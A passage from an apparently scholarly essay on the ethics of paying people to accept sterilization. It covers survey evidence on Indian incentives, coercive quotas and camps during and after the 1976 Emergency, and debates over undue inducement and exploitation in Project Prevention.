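This pattern would arise if 46.8% were really the share of *all* sterilized women who did not gain, made up of the 44.3% who received nothing and another 2.5% who spent at least as much as they received. The other 53.2% would then have gained, which is 96% of those who were paid.

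The earlier survey supports this reading. Mohanty and colleagues report that about 60% of women sterilized in 2010–2014 received money and spent nothing, while 7.5% received money and spent something. So at least 89% of recipients got more than they spent. The published figures for private hospitals are also hard to believe, because they imply that patients who received money were far more likely to get more than they spent at hospitals that usually charge for the operation than at camps run for the public program.

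Even the corrected figure does not measure net gain. The 2015–16 survey asked what a woman had paid for the sterilization, excluding lost wages and the cost of travel, food and childcare. If the later survey did the same, a woman who paid nothing, received 600 rupees and lost 1,000 in wages would count as having gained. The share with a net gain is probably below 96%, but the data from these surveys cannot be used to calculate how far below.

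Woskie and Roseman's figure for the average payment, 3,100 rupees, is also doubtful. In the earlier survey, women spent an average of 1,821 rupees more than they received, which was 79.1% of their total spending. On average, then, they spent about 2,300 rupees and received about 480. Since only 68% of them were paid, the average recipient got about 710 rupees. The same calculation for public health centers gives about 615 rupees per woman, close to the official rate of 600.

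The rise in official rates can't explain the gap, because the later survey includes many women who had the operation years before, and even the 2015–16 rate in priority states was less than half of 3,100 rupees. A more likely cause is how missing answers were recorded. Surveys often store "don't know" as a large number, such as 99,998. Mohanty and colleagues corrected these entries and limited the influence of the most extreme amounts. If Woskie and Roseman's data contained that code and they left it in, having it recorded for about 2.4% of recipients would be enough to raise the average from 710 rupees to 3,100. Until someone checks, the official rates are a better guide to what women receive.

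### Whether any net gain coerces

The 2014 statement by the UN Human Rights Office and six other UN agencies rules out using incentives to induce sterilization and sets no amount below which a payment is acceptable. According to Woskie and Roseman, it also counts sterilization as coerced when someone uses incentives, misinformation or intimidation to *compel* a person to have it. But a woman who has enough to eat and accepts a tubectomy for a net gain of 200 rupees may have been induced without being compelled, provided she could have refused and gone on living as before.

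None of the main accounts of coercion would treat paying a woman 200 rupees to be sterilized as coercive merely because the money is a gain. Calling the payment coercion also puts her in the same category as a woman whom officials sterilized by force, although only the first woman could have refused. The more important questions are what would have happened if she had refused and whether the government had a duty to help her anyway.

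The rule against paying a net gain makes better sense as a safeguard. A clinic can't easily find out which patients are hungry, in debt or under pressure from a husband who wants the money, but it can avoid offering any of them a reward. Since sterilization is meant to be permanent, it may be worth denying many women a harmless bonus to protect a few from a decision they would make only in desperation. On this view, a program that pays a net gain breaks a sensible rule, even though it coerces only some of the people it pays, and perhaps none.

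Woskie and Roseman have a practical reason for defining coercion broadly. Official statistics count every paid sterilization as voluntary, and women's reports of pressure can be difficult to compare between countries. Payment is easier to record. It is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a program, but the number of women paid is a poor estimate of the number coerced. If investigators counted all paid sterilizations as coerced, they could not tell whether a program became less coercive when it stopped paying people during famines but kept the same payments in ordinary years.

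A ban on net gains would also fail to protect some of the women it is meant for. A woman might receive 600 rupees on the day of her operation and lose 600 in wages over the following week. She has no net gain, but if her children have nothing to eat that day, she may accept because the payment comes before the lost wages. If every woman receives the same payment, a woman with no wages to lose gains the most. To avoid every net gain, a clinic would have to pay her less than a better-off woman with a job.

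A program could instead pay each woman for attending a consultation, whether she then chose sterilization, an IUD or nothing. The only extra benefits for choosing sterilization would be paid leave and free transport for the operation, so she could refuse it without giving up the cash. India's present schedule pays most for sterilization, so a woman who refuses it receives less.

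## Recruiters, quotas and forced sterilization in India

Officially, a woman who refuses sterilization at a public clinic in India loses only the payment. But the person who asks her may be her child's teacher, her employer or the clerk who handles her rations, and he may lose money or his job if she refuses. If he punishes her for refusing, he turns the government's offer into a threat.

Under the IUD scheme of 1966, recruiters needed no training and did not have to work for the government, according to Sreenivas's *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India*. A woman who had accepted an IUD could recruit her neighbors, and a husband could collect the fee for bringing in his wife. In December 1975, recruiters were to get 10 rupees for each woman they brought to a Delhi hospital that was trying to break its own record for tubectomies, according to Scroll.in.

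### Fees and quotas

A quota can put much more pressure on a recruiter than a fee does. Suppose one recruiter earns 10 rupees for each person who agrees to sterilization. A schoolteacher earns no fee but must bring in 20 people by the end of the year or lose a month's salary of 300 rupees. The salary figure is invented, but Andhra Pradesh did set its teachers a quota of 20 in 1976.

| People who agree | Recruiter's fees | Teacher's loss |
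|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 300 |
| 19 | 190 | 300 |
| 20 | 200 | 0 |

If the twentieth person refuses, the recruiter misses out on 10 rupees and the teacher loses 300. The teacher could pay a poor man 200 rupees to have a vasectomy and still save 100, so the government's threat to the teacher becomes an offer to the poor man. Or, at no cost to himself, the teacher could tell a pupil's parents that their child will fail unless one of them has the operation.

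A numerical goal does not have to work this way. Hardee and colleagues discuss the 2012 London Summit on Family Planning, which aimed to enable 120 million more women to use contraceptives by 2020. A health ministry can use a figure like that to decide how many supplies to order. The figure becomes dangerous when officials divide it among individual workers and punish those who fall short.

### The drive of 1976

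During the Emergency, the government censored newspapers and could jail its critics without trial. Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's son, held no government post but became the unofficial leader of the sterilization drive. The central government raised its targets for 1976–77, and many state politicians raised them again to please him. The table combines figures from *Data on Sterilization* (2025), by India's Ministry of Home Affairs, with the states' own targets. *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power* takes those state targets from the Shah Commission, the official inquiry into the Emergency.

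| | Sterilizations, 1975–76 | Central target, 1976–77 | State's own target | Sterilizations, 1976–77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh | 165,163 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 741,713 |
| Bihar | 165,531 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 680,000 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 1,500,000 | 837,000 |

Uttar Pradesh performed more than twice as many sterilizations as the central government had asked for but still fell 44% short of its own target. Across India, surgeons performed about 2.6 million sterilizations in 1975–76, slightly more than the target. The next year they performed 8.1 million by the ministry's count, or 8.2 million by Sreenivas's, against a central target of 4.3 million. In 1977–78, after the Emergency, the number fell below a million.

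State governments passed the targets down. Andhra Pradesh divided its target of 600,000 among 22 districts and expected 75 operations a month from each primary health center. Haryana gave its workers a quota of 15 cases a month whether or not they worked in health care. Officials continued to reward workers who met their quotas, but now they also punished those who failed. Uttar Pradesh's *Government Servants (Special Provisions Relating to Family Planning) Rules* (1976) made recruiting part of every government employee's duties and allowed the state to stop the pay of anyone who neglected it. Bihar stopped the salaries of primary school teachers who missed their quotas, and Assam ordered the dismissal of underperforming extension educators. In Rajasthan, a district officer's chances of promotion came to depend partly on local sterilization figures.

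Government employees also had to be sterilized themselves. Haryana gave those with three or more children until the end of October 1976. Under rules published by the legal database Indian Kanoon, apparently also from Uttar Pradesh, eligible employees lost free medical treatment, government housing and subsidized goods if neither they nor their spouses had been sterilized within three months.

Like the health workers in Peru, these employees were only partly to blame for what they did under threat. A teacher who stood to lose his salary had some excuse for pestering his neighbors, but much less for failing a child.

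### Certificates

Employees could meet their quotas by producing certificates that showed they had persuaded someone to be sterilized. Emma Tarlo, an anthropologist who studied one Delhi neighborhood, found that people came to need certificates for other purposes too. As Sreenivas recounts, housing officials demanded them before allotting land to people whose homes the government had demolished. Others needed them for medical care, food rations, and electricity or water connections. One teacher announced that pupils would fail their exams if their parents refused to hand over certificates. Middlemen coerced people into the operation and sold the certificates.

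Tarlo writes that everyone was under pressure in theory, but in practice "that pressure accumulated downwards". A shopkeeper who needed a certificate might buy one, and a foreman might send one of his laborers to be sterilized, but a person with no money and nobody to send had to have the operation.

The teacher's announcement was a threat by both the statistical and the moral test, since the pupils would otherwise have received the marks they had earned and were entitled to them. The offer of land is harder to classify. A family whose house had already been destroyed had nowhere to live, so a plot in return for a certificate improved on what it could expect. But the government had demolished the house, so its position was like that of Zimmerman's kidnapper. Even if officials cleared the slum for some other reason, they were still using a need that the government had created.

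Inspectors told train passengers caught without tickets that they could avoid a fine or jail by having a vasectomy. Usually only those who could not have afforded the ticket agreed. If the fine was fair, Wertheimer and Miller might have to call this an offer. It was still objectionable for the same reason as making Norplant a condition of probation, since dodging a fare has nothing to do with having children.

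Certificates also separated sterilization from family planning. According to The Luminary, a postgraduate magazine at Lancaster University, Tarlo was most struck that people describing their sterilizations never mentioned whether they had wanted more children. They had needed a plot or a job and had to be sterilized to get it. Officials with quotas also had little reason to consider whether people wanted more children, because an operation on a man of 60 counted as much as one on a man of 25. The Shah Commission received 548 complaints about the sterilization of unmarried people and reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations.

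Sometimes officials used force. Residents of Uttawar, a village in Haryana, had asked to postpone the sterilizations until after the harvest. On November 6, 1976, police surrounded the village and arrested the men for supposed anti-national activities. The police took them to a clinic, where staff sterilized them even though doctors objected that some were not eligible.

Nobody knows how many of the 8 million operations were forced or coerced. The increase of 5.5 million over the previous year is a poor estimate, because the government also raised its payments in April 1976, and some people may have agreed to sterilization for the money. Some of the previous year's operations may also have been coerced. In 2025, a member of parliament asked whether official records distinguished voluntary sterilizations from coerced ones. The Ministry of Home Affairs replied with totals for each state but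 did not separate the two.

Voters removed Indira Gandhi's government in March 1977. Officials had risked their pay by missing a sterilization quota, but few were punished for what they did to meet it. In June, the new health minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that the government had not decided to compensate people whom officials had sterilized by force. According to the catalog entry for the Shah Commission's final report, no trials followed, because the Supreme Court found that the special courts set up for them were not legally constituted.

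### An excess or a continuation

The new government appointed the Shah Commission to investigate "excesses", a word that suggests an acceptable program had gone too far. Sreenivas, drawing on work by Rebecca Williams, objects that the commission assumed the program had been voluntary before 1975 and did not question its targets and incentives. In her view, the Emergency grew out of that system.

Coercion had certainly occurred earlier. One district collector in Uttar Pradesh used police vehicles to find men and drive them to a vasectomy camp. Prakash, in *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*, describes how the Health Ministry in the 1960s encouraged mobile teams to sterilize patients in institutions for tuberculosis, leprosy and mental illness. Those patients depended on the staff for everything and could hardly refuse. In 1970, the Ford Foundation, an American funder of the program, sent the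 government a report that raised the possibility of compulsory sterilization. Prakash concludes that coercion was inherent in a program that elites had designed for the poor.

But the program had missed its targets before without resorting to mass force. In the mid-1960s, the government set targets that could be met only if about 4 million women used IUDs. When too few came forward, it introduced payments. In 1976, it could use the police, and its employees were afraid of losing their salaries. Newspapers could not report what was happening, and the new population policy allowed states to make sterilization compulsory. Maharashtra passed a measure requiring sterilization for couples with three or more children, but the Emergency ended before the central government approved the measure. In *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (2014), Williams accepts that the program existed before the Emergency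 but argues that the Emergency gave it new impetus.

Targets and payments were therefore not enough to cause what happened in 1976. But because of them, the government already had a system for counting operations and rewarding the people who supplied patients, so it could turn to coercion quickly. Sreenivas is also right that calling the Emergency an excess made it easier to keep that system. She argues that vasectomy came to stand for everything that had gone wrong, although surgeons had also sterilized more than 2 million women in 1976–77. *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power* describes the population control policy as ending after the Emergency. That is hard to reconcile with the continued sterilization of women, who made up more than 80% of the people sterilized in 1977–78 and nearly all of them in recent years.

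### The camps in Bihar and Chhattisgarh

India officially gave up numerical targets for family planning in 1996, but mass sterilization camps continued. On January 7, 2012, a single surgeon operated on 53 women in two hours at a school in Bihar. Devika Biswas, a health activist, investigated the camp and petitioned the Supreme Court. According to the court's judgment, *Devika Biswas Vs. Union of India* (2016), she found that he had worked by torchlight with the women lying on school desks. The school had no running water, and the surgeon had either no gloves or only one pair. Nobody had counseled the women or told them about the risks. State authorities who looked into some of the women's complaints called the camp a success, apart from some expired medicine, but Bihar later accepted Biswas's main allegations.

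In November 2014, 13 women died after 137 sterilization operations at camps in Bilaspur district, Chhattisgarh. *Robbed of choice and dignity* (2014), a report by several organizations, counts 16 deaths among the women sterilized. Thirty-seven people who had not had surgery developed similar symptoms, and five of them died. The state blamed those five deaths on an antibiotic tablet, Ciprocin 500. Prosecutors charged a doctor and the makers and suppliers of the tablets.

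Biswas told the court that Chhattisgarh set targets for female sterilization and spent 85% of its family planning budget on it. Staff who must meet a target have a reason to operate quickly and to skip the conversation in which a woman might change her mind. But the deaths do not show that anyone coerced the women, and a bad batch of tablets could have killed patients at a well-run hospital.

Recruiters could also turn an offer into a threat by falsely telling people that sterilization was compulsory. Biswas's petition described members of a tribe in Kerala who said government health workers had told them this. Kerala replied that its policy involved no compulsion, but the court noted that the state had not specifically denied the tribe members' account.

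Health workers have a financial reason to persuade people to be sterilized. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare set a fee of 200 rupees for a vasectomy and 150 for a tubectomy, to cover counseling, persuasion and follow-up visits. Because the fee depends on the operation, a health worker who explains the alternatives earns nothing if the client chooses one of them. At least at private clinics, clients who came on their own could claim the recruiter's fee themselves. This gave them a reason to avoid recruiters, but it also increased the reward for having the operation.

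### What the Supreme Court ordered

The Supreme Court ruled in September 2016 that the right to life in India's constitution includes making an informed decision about sterilization, free from coercion. It said the government needed to reconsider how informal targets and incentives affect people whose circumstances leave them with "no meaningful choice". This is close to Olsaretti's standard for a non-voluntary choice.

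The court told the central government to persuade the states to stop holding sterilization camps, though some accounts describe the ruling as a ban. Earlier that year, the government had proposed to replace camps with regular services at fixed facilities within three years, and the court told it to keep to that timetable in any event. It also told both levels of government to strengthen primary health centers, since women would otherwise have had fewer places to go for the operation.

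The court's order on targets was even weaker. The central government maintained that it had set none, but the court found that an informal system seemed to exist. The court left the matter to the "good sense" of the states, even though state officials were accused of setting the targets.

The court did not forbid payments either. It wanted patients to give informed consent and "not an incentivized consent", so it required a checklist in the local language. A doctor and a trained counselor must each certify that the patient has understood it, and she must have about an hour to change her mind. These steps help a woman who does not know that the operation is permanent, but they do much less for one who knows what it involves and agrees because she needs the money. An hour is also too short for her to find food or money elsewhere, and if a recruiter brought her, she may depend on the recruiter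 to get home.

The counselor may be an ASHA, a community health worker who is among the people who can receive the recruiter's fee. The person certifying that a patient decided freely could therefore earn 150 rupees if the patient is sterilized.

The court also suggested that few men accept sterilization partly because they are paid less than women, but the official rates were higher for men. The suggestion also fits poorly with the court's distrust of consent obtained through incentives, because it implies that the government should pay men more.

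Both problems continued. SLIC's *Mistreatment and Coercion Unethical Sterilization in India* (2018) lists targets, camps and a lack of informed consent among violations across India. Anand (2023), in *India declared target-free family planning in ’96*, reports that districts in Uttar Pradesh were still setting sterilization targets nearly seven years after the ruling.

### Paying recruiters or paying acceptors

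Many critics think paying recruiters is worse than paying acceptors. A woman who receives 600 rupees for a tubectomy can weigh the money against what the operation means to her. A recruiter is paid when someone else has the surgery, so he has a reason to play down the risks. His fee also doesn't improve the woman's options. If she owes him money or works on his land, the fee gives him a reason to use that power over her.

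But recruiters can coerce people without being paid. Sreenivas describes L. C. R. Emmet, chief medical officer of an association that served tea estates in Assam in the 1960s. After three girls under 13 had miscarried, he told their husbands to get them to "volunteer" for IUDs or go to the police station. Nothing in the account suggests he earned a fee. He could threaten the husbands because they had broken the law on the age of marriage, and the girls, whom that law was meant to protect, had no say.

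Emmet's case shows that abolishing fees would not be enough, but fees can still do harm by leading people to pressure neighbors they would otherwise have left alone. How much harm depends on what the recruiter controls. A neighbor who earns 10 rupees for walking a woman to a clinic she already wanted to visit is doing useful work. A landlord who earns the same fee for recruiting his tenants is far more dangerous, and so is a teacher who earns no fee but could lose a salary for not recruiting.

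For the same amount of money, it is usually better to pay the acceptor than the recruiter, though husbands or creditors may push her to accept for the money. Threatening recruiters with lost pay or dismissal if they miss a quota is worse than either payment, particularly when they control food, housing or school marks. A program that needs recruiters could pay them the same fee for each consultation, whatever the woman decides, and bar her landlord, employer and child's teacher from recruiting her. Some recruiters would probably invent consultations to collect more fees, but wasting government money is less harmful than pressuring women into sterilization.

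## Undue inducement and exploitation

A payment can wrong the person who takes it even if it does not coerce her. It may be an undue inducement, which leads her to misjudge what she is giving up, or it may exploit her weak position.

Critics have accused Project Prevention, an American charity that pays people who use drugs to accept sterilization or long-acting contraception, of both undue inducement and exploitation. Barbara Harris founded the charity in 1997. It paid $200 at first and later $300, and according to VICE's *This Woman Pays Drug Users Not to Have Kids*, it has paid more than 7,000 people, mostly women. One of them, according to the Las Vegas Sun, was Genesia Smith, a 24-year-old mother of three who sold sex to buy crack cocaine. She took $200 for contraceptive injections and, a year later, another $200 for a tubal ligation.

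### When a reward distorts judgment

Research ethicists developed the idea of undue inducement to decide how much to pay people in medical trials. A strict definition, of the kind the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel has discussed, has four conditions:

- The reward is so attractive that it is hard to turn down.
- It impairs the person's judgment.
- As a result, she takes a serious risk.
- Taking that risk goes against her settled interests.

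A high salary may meet the first condition without meeting the others, and so may the money a hungry laborer accepts for a vasectomy. Das (2005), in *The ethical implications of the targeted population programme proposed by the UPA*, writes that for an Indian family in need such a gift becomes "imperative for survival". But a man who accepts it to feed his children may fully understand his situation, and feeding them may matter more to him than having another child. His judgment then isn't impaired, so if someone has wronged him, the wrong is not undue inducement in this sense.

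Emanuel thinks research ethics can do without the worry about undue inducement. Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026) set out his argument in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*. An ethics committee has to reject any trial with unreasonable risks before the researchers recruit anyone. Whoever then joins is taking a reasonable risk, even if she thought about little except the money. If the committee approves a dangerous trial, it has failed, and cutting the payment would not make the trial safe. The evidence gives Emanuel some support. Studies that Al and colleagues cite found that large payments did not change how people saw a trial's risks, and one suggests that large payments may make people more cautious.

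Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, treat undue influence as a corruption of judgment rather than a kind of coercion. They too conclude that most incentives in research are innocuous.

Emanuel's argument works less well for sterilization. A health ministry can insist on trained surgeons and clean instruments, which would have helped the women at the camps in Bihar, but surgery is only part of the risk. Permanent infertility may do no harm to a woman of 44 with four children, but choosing it could be the worst decision of a 24-year-old woman's life. A committee can approve a blood test for everyone who meets a trial's entry rules because the needle affects them all in much the same way, but it can't decide in advance that permanent infertility is reasonable for everyone who wants $300.

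The effects of the operation also last much longer than the need for money. A craving may pass in a day and a debt in a month, but Smith probably had 20 fertile years ahead of her. People who join a trial for the money can usually drop out when they no longer need it. Smith could do the same with the injections by missing her next appointment, but not with the tubal ligation.

Al and colleagues defend a broader idea of undue inducement that does not depend on risk. Someone may distrust the researchers and strongly prefer not to take part, yet find herself unable to turn down the money. In their view, this undermines her consent even if the trial is safe. She must feel alienated from her decision when she looks back on how she came to make it, which is more than the reluctance someone might feel about going to work. They suggest a provisional limit of 100 euros for trial incentives, on top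 of compensation. *What Are Fair Study Benefits in International Health Research* describes a similar concern in Kilifi, Kenya, where some community members who were consulted valued free choice for its own sake and feared that too many benefits would "corrode" people's reasoning.

One objection to limiting payments is that a committee should not decide how much money is too tempting for someone else. *Compensation for cures* questions whether experts can judge this better than a participant who understands the risks. That is a good reason not to cap payments for a week of blood tests. A sterilization clinic has less need to overrule a patient's decision, because it can ask the patient to come back later, as it could with the hungry laborer.

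### Regret among paid and unpaid women

Al and colleagues suggest measuring alienation indirectly, through regret and dropout rates. Only regret applies to sterilization, since a person cannot drop out of it. Bansal, Dwivedi and Shirisha (2022), in *Sterilization incentives and associated regret among ever married women in India*, looked for regret among 194,207 sterilized women in the national survey of 2015–16. They expected that some couples would accept sterilization for the money and later regret it.

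| | Regret, not paid | Regret, paid |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| Public facilities (model estimate) | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Private facilities (model estimate) | 6.6% | 7.7% |

Women who had received money were slightly less likely to regret the operation. After adjustment for age at sterilization, number of children, quality of care and other factors, their odds of regret were 13% lower than those of unpaid women (odds ratio 0.87). The study's abstract says "33% less likely", but this must be a mistake, since even the unadjusted percentages give odds only 17% lower.

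In India, regret was no higher among women who took payment for the operation than among those who did not. It should have been higher if the payments regularly drew women into operations they did not want. Bansal and colleagues nevertheless write that lucrative offers attracted women who eventually regretted their decision, which may be true of some women but is not shown by their survey.

The result doesn't rule out undue inducement either. Women who were paid were also more likely to have used public clinics and received free care. The average woman spent 270 rupees on the operation at a public facility and 8,241 at a private one. At public facilities, the estimated rate of regret in the model was 6.7% for women who had no net expense and 11.7% for those left 3,000 rupees or more out of pocket. Unpaid women may therefore be more likely to regret the operation because a supposedly free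 clinic charged them or treated them badly in some other way, and not because they chose more freely. At private facilities, where few women received money, those who did were more likely to regret the operation.

Regret is also a poor guide to how a woman made her decision. The survey relied on what women were willing to tell an interviewer, often many years after the operation. Among women who had lost a child since being sterilized, 14.6% reported regret, compared with 6.8% of those who had never lost one. A woman might decide freely and for good reasons, then regret it after her son dies, while another might agree in a panic over a debt and later be glad she has no more children.

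An overall regret rate can hide a small group of women whom the money harmed. Suppose that 2% of the paid women accepted in desperation, and that 30% of them regret it. If 5.8% of the other paid women also regret it, the overall rate is (0.02 × 30%) + (0.98 × 5.8%), or about 6.3%, which is the rate Bansal and colleagues found.

A better test would compare women at the same kind of clinic before and after the payment changed. India's priority states raised the payment for a tubectomy, while the other states did not. If regret rose only in the priority states, the larger payment would be a likely cause.

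### A fair price

A deal can be unfair even if both sides understand it, agree to it and gain from it. Suppose a woman who is behind on her rent would accept sterilization for anything over $200, and a payer would pay up to $5,000. If they settle on $300, she gains $100 and the payer gains $4,700. She is better off than with no offer, but she can object that her debt let the payer get for $300 something it would have paid $5,000 for.

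It is hard to say what the payer should have offered instead. Dividing the gain equally would give a price of $2,600 and leave each side $2,400 better off, but that calculation starts from the $200 she would accept while in debt. If she would want at least $2,000 in an ordinary month, an equal division would give $3,500. Competition does not settle the matter either, because several payers looking for one patient would bid the price up toward $5,000, while many indebted women looking for one payer would push it down toward $200.

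A more promising standard is the least she would accept if she were not in trouble, because a payer who offers less is profiting from her trouble. By this standard, paying her $300 is exploitative and paying her $3,000 is not. But the higher payment may be harder to refuse, so it might remove the exploitation while making the inducement worse.

The effect of offering a woman $300 to give up the chance of having more children depends on the woman. Suppose that Ann, Beth and Carla are all behind on their rent this month. Ann has already decided to have no more children. Beth would want $2,000 in an ordinary month, but this month she would accept $300. Carla would refuse any sum in an ordinary month, and she would still refuse $300 now.

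| | Offer of $300 | Offer of $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Accepts; gains $300 | Accepts; gains $3,000 |
| Beth | Accepts; gets $1,700 less than her ordinary price | Accepts; gets $1,000 more than her ordinary price |
| Carla | Refuses | Accepts, against her settled wishes |

The low price doesn't tempt Carla, but it exploits Beth. The high price is fair to Beth but tempts Carla into an operation that she would refuse in any other month. Avoiding one problem creates the other only because the payer can't tell what each woman wants and makes them both the same offer. If the payer promised $3,000 but operated three months later, after the rent was paid, Beth would probably still accept and Carla would probably refuse. The delay would do little to help a woman who is behind on her rent every month.

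Some ethicists want medical research to pay participants more. *Payment in challenge studies*, on trials that deliberately infect volunteers, argues that exaggerated fears of coercion and undue inducement lead to underpayment and sometimes exploitation. Al and colleagues reply that a small incentive can't exploit anyone, because it is extra money that nobody has a claim to, unlike the compensation researchers owe participants for their time and discomfort.

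This reply is too simple even for ordinary bargains. Someone who pays a starving man $1 for a good watch exploits him, even though the man had no claim to that buyer's business. The reply is even harder to apply to sterilization, because the main thing a woman gives up is her fertility. If compensation covers only her wages, travel and recovery, she gets nothing for her fertility except the incentive. If it has to cover her fertility as well, the payment might come to thousands of dollars, and it would tempt Carla as much as any bonus even if it were called compensation.

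Harris's charity makes no profit from its clients, but the bargain could still be unfair, since other people may benefit from it. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Contraceptive services, financial incentives may help those with OUD prevent unintended pregnancy* reports on an American trial of contraceptive services for women with opioid use disorder, in which each dollar spent on services with financial incentives yielded an estimated $6.14 in benefits to society. If sterilization saves taxpayers money on a similar scale, they may be getting a lot for the $300.

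### Harris and her critics

To qualify for the money, a woman must prove that she uses drugs, for example with an arrest document or a letter from a rehabilitation clinic, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Program Pays Drug Addicts to Take Birth Control or Undergo Sterilization*. She must also show medical evidence of the procedure before the charity pays her. According to BBC figures repeated in Sociology Lens' *On the ethics and consequences of Project Prevention*, 1,226 of 3,242 clients (38%) had chosen sterilization.

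Harris defends the program on behalf of the children. In 2010 she asked why a woman's right to procreate should matter more than a child's right to a normal life (quoted in Salon, 2012). She told VICE that nobody has a right to "force-feed any child drugs". She replied to critics who would rather fund drug treatment that treatment is a gamble, because women relapse and can still become pregnant.

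Some clients agree with her. Time's *Why Drug Addicts Are Getting Sterilized for Cash* describes Chavarria, a 32-year-old Californian who used methamphetamine while pregnant with twins. Child protection officers took the twins and her three other children into custody. She went through counseling and rehabilitation, had a tubal ligation, and said that when you stop having children, "it makes you think about what else you can do in life".

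Harris's appeal to the child's rights is weaker than it sounds, because a payment that prevents a conception doesn't give any child a normal life. She can still argue that it is good to prevent births that would probably lead to suffering, but these children's prospects are less certain than she suggests. Olsen, Banwell and Madden (2014), in *Contraception, punishment and women who use drugs*, note that research on heroin use in pregnancy often fails to separate heroin's effects from those of poverty and tobacco. They interviewed 90 Australian women who injected drugs or had done so, and 75% had at least one child living with them. They recruited the women through clinics and support groups, so women with less stable lives may be missing.

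Critics object that the $300 subsidizes the addiction, and that the charity pays for birth control without helping with drug dependence, debt or housing. Wolf's law review note *What Money Cannot Buy*, written when the payment was $200, calls the program eugenic and says the money coerces clients who are disproportionately poor women of color. James Hughes, a bioethicist who defends Harris in IEET's *"We'll PAY You Not To Have Kids"*, replies that the old eugenics forced people to be sterilized because of racist theories about inherited criminality, while this program pays volunteers. Wertheimer and Miller's objections apply to the claim that the payment is coercive. But according to Woskie and Roseman, the Tiahrt Amendment bars US-funded family planning programs abroad from rewarding anyone for accepting contraception.

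Undue inducement is a more convincing charge. Someone who craves a drug may value $300 far more today than she would next week, which fits the condition about impaired judgment. The charity requires clients who choose sterilization to be sober when they decide, but a woman can be sober because she has run out of money for drugs, and the offer may be hardest to refuse then. The rule also gives her a reason to hide recent drug use. Chavarria's decision looks much sounder, because she made it after treatment and later defended it.

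People can choose sterilization hastily even when no one pays them. Diane, whom Olsen and colleagues interviewed, had her tubes tied at 21, when she was homeless and using drugs heavily. She had had trouble with the pill and an IUD, and she assumed she was "always going to be an addict". In her mid-forties, she described her drug use as past. Nothing in her account suggests that anyone paid her. A ban on payments would not have protected her, though a doctor might have by finding her a reversible method she could tolerate.

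Many women who use drugs already want effective contraception. In the American trial, about half the participants said they would like an implant or an IUD, yet none of the women receiving usual care had one at either assessment. About 20% of the women who got contraceptive services received a long-acting method, as did about 40% of those who got the same services plus incentives. Money may help, as Harris could say, but if half of these women already want the method, a clinic should begin by making it easy to get.

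### Treating fertility as something to buy

The political philosopher Michael Sandel (2012), in *What Money Can't Buy*, accepts the worry that an addicted woman may find Harris's cash too tempting to resist, but he also objects that the bargain is corrupt. To corrupt something, in his sense, is to treat it according to a lower standard than it deserves. He writes that Harris treats her clients as "damaged baby-making machines that can be switched off for a fee", and that women who accept the offer go along with this view of themselves. This objection would still apply if the fee were higher or the decision calmer.

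Brown (2016), in *Social values and the corruption argument against financial incentives for healthy behaviour*, distinguishes two claims in Sandel's work. The first is that money may backfire by crowding out the motives people already had. The second is that it may succeed but replace a better motive with a worse one. Sandel's favorite example of money backfiring is a group of Israeli daycare centers where more parents came late after the centers began to fine them. He thinks the parents stopped feeling guilty and treated the fine as a fee. Brown points out that these were private centers whose parents were already paying for care, and that the fine may have reassured them that nothing worse would happen. Against the second claim, Brown argues that we don't usually think less of doctors for saving lives on a salary.

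The philosopher Debra Satz replies similarly in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition* that people can buy and sell a Bible without thinking its price expresses its worth, and that a paid caregiver can love the children she looks after. Even if selling something does express a low view of it, that is not enough to justify a ban. Chavarria took the money and seems to have been thinking about her future, not seeing herself as a machine.

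Sandel's argument is stronger when it concerns what the payer expresses. Open Society Foundations' *Preventing Project Prevention* quotes Harris defending her program by saying "We don't allow dogs to breed". One of her flyers reads "Don't let a pregnancy ruin your drug habit". If a charity offered $300 to anyone who wanted an IUD, including nurses and lawyers, it would still be buying a decision about fertility, but the offer would be much less insulting. Singling clients out as people who should not have children degrades them more than the $300 does, and Baroda's bonus for men with leprosy singled people out in much the same way.

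### Paying only for reversible methods

Hughes supports Harris's aims but prefers reversible methods to sterilization. *Embrace the controversy* (2010), a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, proposes making long-acting contraceptives the main option for drug users and suggests vouchers that can't be spent on drugs. It would still reward sterilization for people with a sustained desire to have no more children, as long as the reward is the same for either method, whereas a stricter program would not pay for any permanent method.

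Harris's own argument about relapse favors the stricter rule. If the outcome of treatment is uncertain, some women will relapse and others will recover. A five-year implant prevents pregnancy during a relapse and lets a woman who recovers have a child later. Sterilization does no more for a woman who relapses, and it prevents a woman who recovers from having a child. Olsen and colleagues found that most of the women they interviewed wanted to keep their options open. Rebecca, who was 23, chose injections because she hoped to have a child once she could look after one properly.

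The rule would do Ann little harm, since she could still have a free sterilization without the bonus. It would protect Carla from a permanent mistake, but other mistakes would still be possible. For example, a woman of 38 who spends five years on an implant may use up her last fertile years. Implants also need a trained provider, which gives another person a chance to influence the decision, as Boydell and colleagues point out. Injections are safer in this respect because a woman can stop by staying home, but Project Prevention no longer pays for them.

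The terms of payment also affect how free a woman is to stop using a contraceptive. If the charity pays $300 when a woman gets a five-year implant and lets her keep the money after having it removed, she is free to change her mind, but some women will take the $300 and have the implant out the next week. Paying $5 a month for 60 months would prevent this, but then a woman who finds the implant unbearable would lose income by having it removed. One woman told Olsen and colleagues that she "kept bleeding all the time" with hers. Demanding the $300 back would be worse, because a woman who had spent it might have to keep the implant until she could repay.

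Paying equally for reversible and permanent methods does not remove the financial incentive for sterilization if a program pays the same person twice. Smith began with injections, the method that was easiest to stop, and a year later she could get another $200 only by switching to a different method. If the charity had paid her nothing more for switching to sterilization, she could still have had the operation, but she would have had no financial reason to choose it.

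## Food, welfare and public rights made conditional on having fewer children

Project Prevention pays its clients with donors' money, to which they had no prior claim. Governments have often offered other things, such as relief wheat, a welfare grant or the right to stand for a village council. If people already had a claim to these things, the government is making them meet a condition to get what it owed them.

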